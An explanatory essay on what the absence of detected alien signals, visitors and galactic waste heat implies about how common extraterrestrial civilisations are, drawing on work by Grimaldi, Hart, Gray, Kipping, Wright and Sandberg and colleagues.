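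The 10 per cent figure depends heavily on the lower end of the prior. Moving that end to 10^-20, one of the alternatives that Grimaldi and Marcy try, would cut the figure to about 5 per cent with the same observations. The upper limit is much less sensitive to this choice. By the rule of three, such a survey would show that fewer than about 9,000 Arecibo-like signals cross the Earth, wherever that end is set.

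Grimaldi and Marcy calculate that astronomers could reasonably exclude these transmitters from the Galaxy only if they searched the whole sky out to about 40,000 light years and found nothing. That would take telescopes thousands of times more sensitive than today's. Even if a whole-sky search with the planned second phase of the Square Kilometre Array found nothing, there would still be about a 20 per cent probability that an average of at least one such signal crosses the Earth.

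A detection would be far more informative. One signal from within 1,000 light years would make it almost certain that more than 100 others are crossing the Earth, because a lone transmitter would be very unlikely to lie in the nearest three-thousandth of the Galaxy. Haqq-Misra, Berea and colleagues, including Grimaldi, conclude in the 2019 white paper *Searching for Technosignatures* that the null result so far "has only a very modest informative value". They want astronomers to apply the method to real surveys, partly to work out in advance how much searching without a detection would make it hard to justify more.

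### If no signal has reached the Earth

Grimaldi (2023), in *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection*, derives much stronger limits from a different assumption, that no artificial signal has crossed the Earth since SETI began. A transmission sent in all directions spreads out as a shell whose thickness is the distance light travels while the transmitter is on, and every shell eventually crosses the Earth. If the Galaxy produces transmissions at a steady rate, they start arriving here at the same rate. A long gap between arrivals therefore suggests a low rate for the whole Galaxy, and the calculation doesn't require knowing how far away the transmitters are or how long they last.

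If the Galaxy produces Γ transmissions a year, the likelihood of a 60-year gap is e^(−60Γ). The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/60 a year, or five per century. Grimaldi gets the same figure from a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, and lower figures from two priors that give more weight to low rates.

| What the prior is uniform in | Upper limit per century (95%) | Median wait for the next signal |
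|---|---|---|
| The rate | 5 | 60 years |
| The square root of the rate | 3 | 170 years |
| The logarithm of the rate | 1 | 1,800 years |

These limits are comparable to the rate of supernovae in the Galaxy. If half of the transmissions were narrow beams pointing in random directions, the limits would double, because nearly all of those beams would miss us.

No radio survey has come close to a limit of this kind, because the limit depends on a much stronger premise than "nobody has detected a signal". The premise covers every wavelength, every direction and signals too faint for any telescope. Grimaldi acknowledges that nobody knows whether it is true. Anyone who accepts Tarter's argument has little reason to believe it, since finding nothing in such a small search doesn't show that no signals reached Earth.

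The premise is also less plausible if transmitters are long-lived. At five transmissions per century, each lasting 1,000 years, about 50 signals would be crossing the Earth at any time. Grimaldi finds that the chance of such a gap is still 20 per cent if transmissions last 1,100 years on average under the middle prior, or 16,600 years under the prior that most favours low rates.

### If signals arrived unnoticed

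Grimaldi (2026), in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species*, starts from the opposite assumption, that at least one signal has crossed the Earth unnoticed in the past 65 years. If so, others might be arriving now. Grimaldi calculates how many unnoticed signals would be needed for a 95 per cent chance that one from within a given distance is crossing the Earth today.

For signals from anywhere in the Galaxy that last 1,000 years or more, the required number of unnoticed signals is only five. For signals that last a day, it is about 100,000, because most would have ended before anybody looked. The number is also higher for shorter distances, and a 95 per cent chance of a long-lived signal from within 1,000 light years requires about 10,000 unnoticed ones. Only about one transmitter in 3,000 lies that close, so it takes roughly 9,000 signals for three to come from within range.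 Grimaldi equates the 10,000 to one unnoticed contact every two days, although signals that last for millennia would mostly have been present throughout the 65 years.

The number falls below 65, or one a year, only for searches that reach about 12,000 light years. It would also be lower if nearly all transmitters were clustered around the Sun, or if they had become common only in the past thousand years or so, but Grimaldi considers both implausible. Grimaldi concludes that the best prospects are in searches out to several thousand light years, and that even there astronomers should expect only a few detectable signals. That expectation follows largely from the choice of 95 per cent, because a 95 per cent chance of at least one signal requires an average of about three, and it would be higher if more signals had gone unnoticed in the past.

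The case against nearby signals depends on whether so many signals could plausibly have gone unnoticed. Grimaldi compares their number with the number of habitable planets within the search distance, and finds that the signals outnumber the planets when that distance is only a few hundred light years. But the signals could have come from anywhere in the Galaxy, so it would be fairer to compare them with all of its habitable planets, about 10 billion by the paper's estimate. Ten thousand signals would then require one transmitter for every million habitable planets, or one for every ten million stars. The 692-star survey rules out only rates tens of thousands of times higher than that.

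## Arguments from silence that do not depend on radio searches

A civilisation that never sent a radio signal might still have travelled to Earth. In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) argued from the observation that none has come and stayed, which he called Fact A. Hart reasoned that if the Galaxy had other civilisations, some would have learned to travel between the stars and would have settled the whole Galaxy long ago, including the Earth. Because they are not here, he argued, they probably do not exist. He concluded that an extensive radio search was "probably a waste of time and money".

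### From travel to settlement

Hart first considered whether anyone could make the journey. At a tenth of the speed of light, a trip to Sirius takes 88 years. The crew could sleep through it, or their children could complete it. Hart calculated that a fusion rocket that used a third of its energy would need to start with about nine times its own weight in fuel.

Enrico Fermi seems to have doubted that interstellar journeys happen. He asked "Where is everybody?" at a lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, and *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray 2016) collects the other guests' recollections. Herbert York recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it. Gray found no printed use of "Fermi paradox" before 1977, two years after Hart's paper. Gray also denies that it is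 a paradox, because it depends on four unproven assumptions: that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle the Earth too, and that they would then stay for millions or billions of years.

Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that the history of a name is irrelevant to whether the problem is real, and that advances in astrobiology have made it worse. He is right about the name, but his reply does not affect Gray's four assumptions.

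The assumption about speed is the safest of the four. Hart imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, with each colony later sending out its own. If nobody paused between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. If settlers haven't had time to get here, they must have started within the last 2 million years or so. Hart thought this too great a coincidence, because 2 million years is only about 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's 10-billion-year history.

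Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, question the growth that this calculation assumes. Human populations that expand exponentially often exhaust their resources, and some populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari, don't expand that way. If civilisations elsewhere face similar limits, Fact A rules out only those that kept growing fast.

But filling the Galaxy doesn't require fast growth by human standards. Going from one star to 10^11 takes about 37 doublings, so a civilisation that doubled its number of settled systems every 100 million years would finish in under 4 billion years. Haqq-Misra and Baum's other suggestion, that settlers filled the Galaxy and then collapsed, is harder to dismiss, although the collapse would have to include every colony near us.

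Wright and colleagues doubt that arrival would mean permanent settlement. People can fly across the Earth in days and have had aircraft for decades, so the crossing time is as small a share of the time available as in Hart's Galaxy. Yet most spots on Earth show no obvious sign of people. One weakness of this comparison is that a patch of ocean has gone unsettled for only a few decades of air travel, whereas the Solar System has been open to settlement for 4.5 billion years. Fact A also looks much less certain if it means that the Solar System contains no alien machines, because astronomers have hardly searched for any. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that a probe up to 10 metres across could be in the asteroid belt unnoticed.

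### One exception is enough

Many explanations of Fact A concern what aliens choose to do. They may prefer contemplation to travel, destroy themselves in wars, or keep the Earth as a nature reserve. Hart objects that any such explanation has to hold for every civilisation at every stage of its history. Even if the inhabitants of a planet around Vega had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, they might have changed their minds a thousand years later, and their lack of interest wouldn't explain why nobody came from Sirius.

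In *Why Silence Puzzles*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson adds that civilisations also vary internally, and that a small faction would be enough to fill an empty galaxy. A civilisation about a thousand years ahead of ours could use a billionth of its resources or less to launch a self-reproducing seed, whose descendants could fill the galaxy within a billion years. Hanson compares the Galaxy to a dense, dry forest in which one tree burned a few days ago. Anyone who knew about that tree should be surprised to find the trees around them unburned.

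In 1980, Frank Tipler argued that a self-replicating machine with roughly human intelligence could explore or colonise the Galaxy in less than 300 million years, even with the rockets of the time. As Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* explains, each probe would build the next generation from materials it found on arrival, so the senders would pay only for the first. Gray objects that the machines would have to carry out their instructions for hundreds of millions of years without deviating or evolving. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested in 1983 that some civilisations might build other machines to hunt the probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports that later modelling by Duncan Forgan found that such predators generally wouldn't reduce the number of probes by much.

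Suppose that the Galaxy has had 10,000 civilisations and that each had an independent 1 per cent chance of starting an expansion that reached us and lasted. The chance that none did is about 2×10^-44. The rule of three, applied to Fact A, would limit each civilisation's chance to 0.03 per cent or less. Fact A is therefore strong evidence against civilisations that expand, but no evidence against those that don't.

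The calculation also assumes that civilisations succeed or fail independently. If lasting interstellar settlement is physically impossible, all 10,000 of them will fail at it. Hanson's point about diversity is therefore a good answer to explanations based on aliens' motives, but a poor one to explanations based on technical limits.

Kipping extends the argument to the whole Universe. In this model, each galaxy has a small, constant chance of producing an "infection", meaning anything artificial that spreads and leaves no room for observers like us. Every infection grows as a sphere at a fixed speed while the expansion of the Universe carries its targets away. If an average of X infections would have reached a galaxy by now, the infected fraction is

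*f* = 1 − e^(−X)

Half the Universe would be infected by now if one galaxy in a million, or about one star in 10^17, had ever started an infection that spread at a tenth of the speed of light. This assumes that infections could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Kipping told Universe Today that the resulting limit is "by far the strongest statistical statement we can make in all of SETI".

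Kipping's paper is more cautious because of a selection effect. If infections leave no room for observers, then observers will always find themselves in an uninfected region, even if 99.9 per cent of the Universe is infected. On one view of how to reason from our own existence, we can therefore learn almost nothing about *f* from finding ourselves here. On another, which favours hypotheses under which more observers exist, the best-supported value of *f* is about 63 per cent. Philosophers have not settled which view is right. Hart's argument has the same problem if settlers on the early Earth would have prevented humans from evolving.

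### Waste heat from other galaxies

Looking at other galaxies avoids much of this selection effect, since events there need not have stopped us from existing. It also doesn't require anyone to send a signal. Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilisation that runs on starlight has to get rid of the energy as heat. Collectors at about room temperature would radiate mostly at wavelengths near 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. If a civilisation surrounded many of its galaxy's stars with collectors, the galaxy would look fainter than expected in visible light and brighter than expected in the infrared.

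In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues reported that, among about 100,000 galaxies that NASA's WISE satellite had observed, they found none in which a civilisation was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight. Ćirković later wrote that this result would "tremendously limit the parameter space describing very advanced civilizations". Wright and colleagues disagree and call it a weak first limit, because 85 per cent is close to the most that any civilisation could capture.

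If the survey would have recognised every such galaxy, the rule of three puts them at fewer than one in 33,000. That tightly limits how common they are, but the survey limits energy use only loosely, since a civilisation that took half of its galaxy's starlight could have escaped notice.

Two studies from 2026 lower the energy threshold. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) estimates how much waste heat each of 19,617 galaxies could emit if all its light in WISE's longer-wavelength bands came from technology. For collectors at 300 kelvin, the typical upper limit is 1.8 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like ours. The paper concludes that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies emit waste heat equal to 21 per cent or more of the starlight of a galaxy like ours.

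The 0.016 per cent figure seems too strong, because the calculation includes only the roughly 18,600 galaxies whose waste-heat cap is below the 21 per cent threshold. A galaxy that produced that much waste heat would drop out of the count. About 1,000 galaxies, or 5 per cent of the sample, did drop out. Ordinary dust probably explains their brightness, but this method can't distinguish dust from technology.

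Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, try to make that distinction by modelling each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. They tested the method by adding simulated waste heat to the data. The method detected this heat in half of the elliptical galaxies when it corresponded to a civilisation using 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. For spirals, which have more warm dust, the figure was about 20 per cent.

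None of the 129 real galaxies passed the test for waste heat. Because the sample is so small, this shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have a civilisation using a quarter of the starlight, and fewer than 14.6 per cent have one using 5 per cent. Black holes hidden in dust can still be mistaken for technology. When the model allowed for technology in the galaxy M77, it attributed 18 per cent of the starlight to technology, and the apparent signal was concentrated around the black hole at the galaxy's centre.

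Other limits cover more galaxies but apply to more extreme civilisations. According to Curtis and colleagues, a 2016 study by Brian Lacki covered about three million galaxies and found none entirely enclosed behind a screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) uses counts of radio sources to show that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies emits artificial radio power comparable to a whole galaxy's output.

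These results count against Hart's kind of expansion only if the settlers also use a lot of energy. Curtis and colleagues expect settlers to cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, so nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled. But their method detects only energy use about 20 orders of magnitude greater than the solar power humanity now captures in space. Settlers around every star in a galaxy would go unnoticed if they used only a thousandth of its light.

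### Why an empty Galaxy need not be surprising

Fact A and the missing waste heat are puzzling only to someone who expected other civilizations to exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this expectation comes from misusing the Drake equation. People usually multiply together a single best guess for each factor, which treats every guess as certain.

They illustrate the mistake with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying nine of these gives one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 10^11. If that rate were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7×10^-44. When a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies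 raise it, and the median is only about 9.

Sandberg and colleagues then randomly recombined published estimates for each of Drake's factors and got a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable Universe. When they used their own ranges for the factors, the chances rose to 52 and 38 per cent.

The higher figures depend mostly on how often life begins on a suitable planet. Nobody knows what chemical steps the origin of life took, and Sandberg and colleagues think the plausible rates span at least 200 powers of ten. They model the rate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on one origin of life per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, they put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 41 per cent.

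The width of the curve largely determines that result. A curve this wide has about 41 per cent of its weight below one origin of life per hundred billion planets, whereas a curve with a standard deviation of 5 powers of ten would have only about 1.4 per cent there. Anyone who thinks life starts easily will therefore reject the 52 per cent. Kipping told Universe Today that life's early start on Earth strongly suggests that it does start easily. Sandberg and colleagues consider the early start weak evidence, because observers can find themselves only on planets where life began.

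They next ask how much the lack of any sign of aliens should change these probabilities, and the answer depends on what they assume we have observed.

| What we have observed | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable Universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing taken into account | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% |
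| No galaxy-scale engineering in the WISE survey | 66% | 54% |
| No settlement has ever reached our part of the Galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The searches of nearby stars make little difference, which is consistent with the weak limits from radio searches. The waste-heat figure is based on the assumptions that galaxy-scale engineering has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and that, if it is, 1 per cent of civilisations achieve it. Because the engineering may be impossible, the waste-heat survey can at most halve the odds of a crowded Universe relative to an empty one.

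The 99.6 per cent figure relies on Hart's assumptions, since the settlement model has no term for civilisations that stay at home. Sandberg and colleagues do allow for a systematic error, such as settlement being impossible or our failing to recognise it. By their formula, a 10 per cent chance of such an error would reduce the figure to about 90 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance to about 67 per cent.

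Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence gives no reason to think, as some people do, that civilisations soon destroy themselves. Evidence that other civilisations are absent mostly lowers the estimates of the most uncertain factors, chiefly the origin of life in their model. Depending on the observation, the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. Their conclusion would no longer hold if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps that led to us to less than about seven powers of ten without finding any of them very improbable.

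The same ranges also allow for very many civilisations. Before any observation, the average number in the Galaxy is 27 million, although the median is 0.32. Finding nothing at 1,000 stars reduces the average to 2.5 million and leaves a 47 per cent chance that other civilisations exist in the Galaxy. Those odds are a reason to continue radio searches, although Hart thought an empty Galaxy made them pointless.
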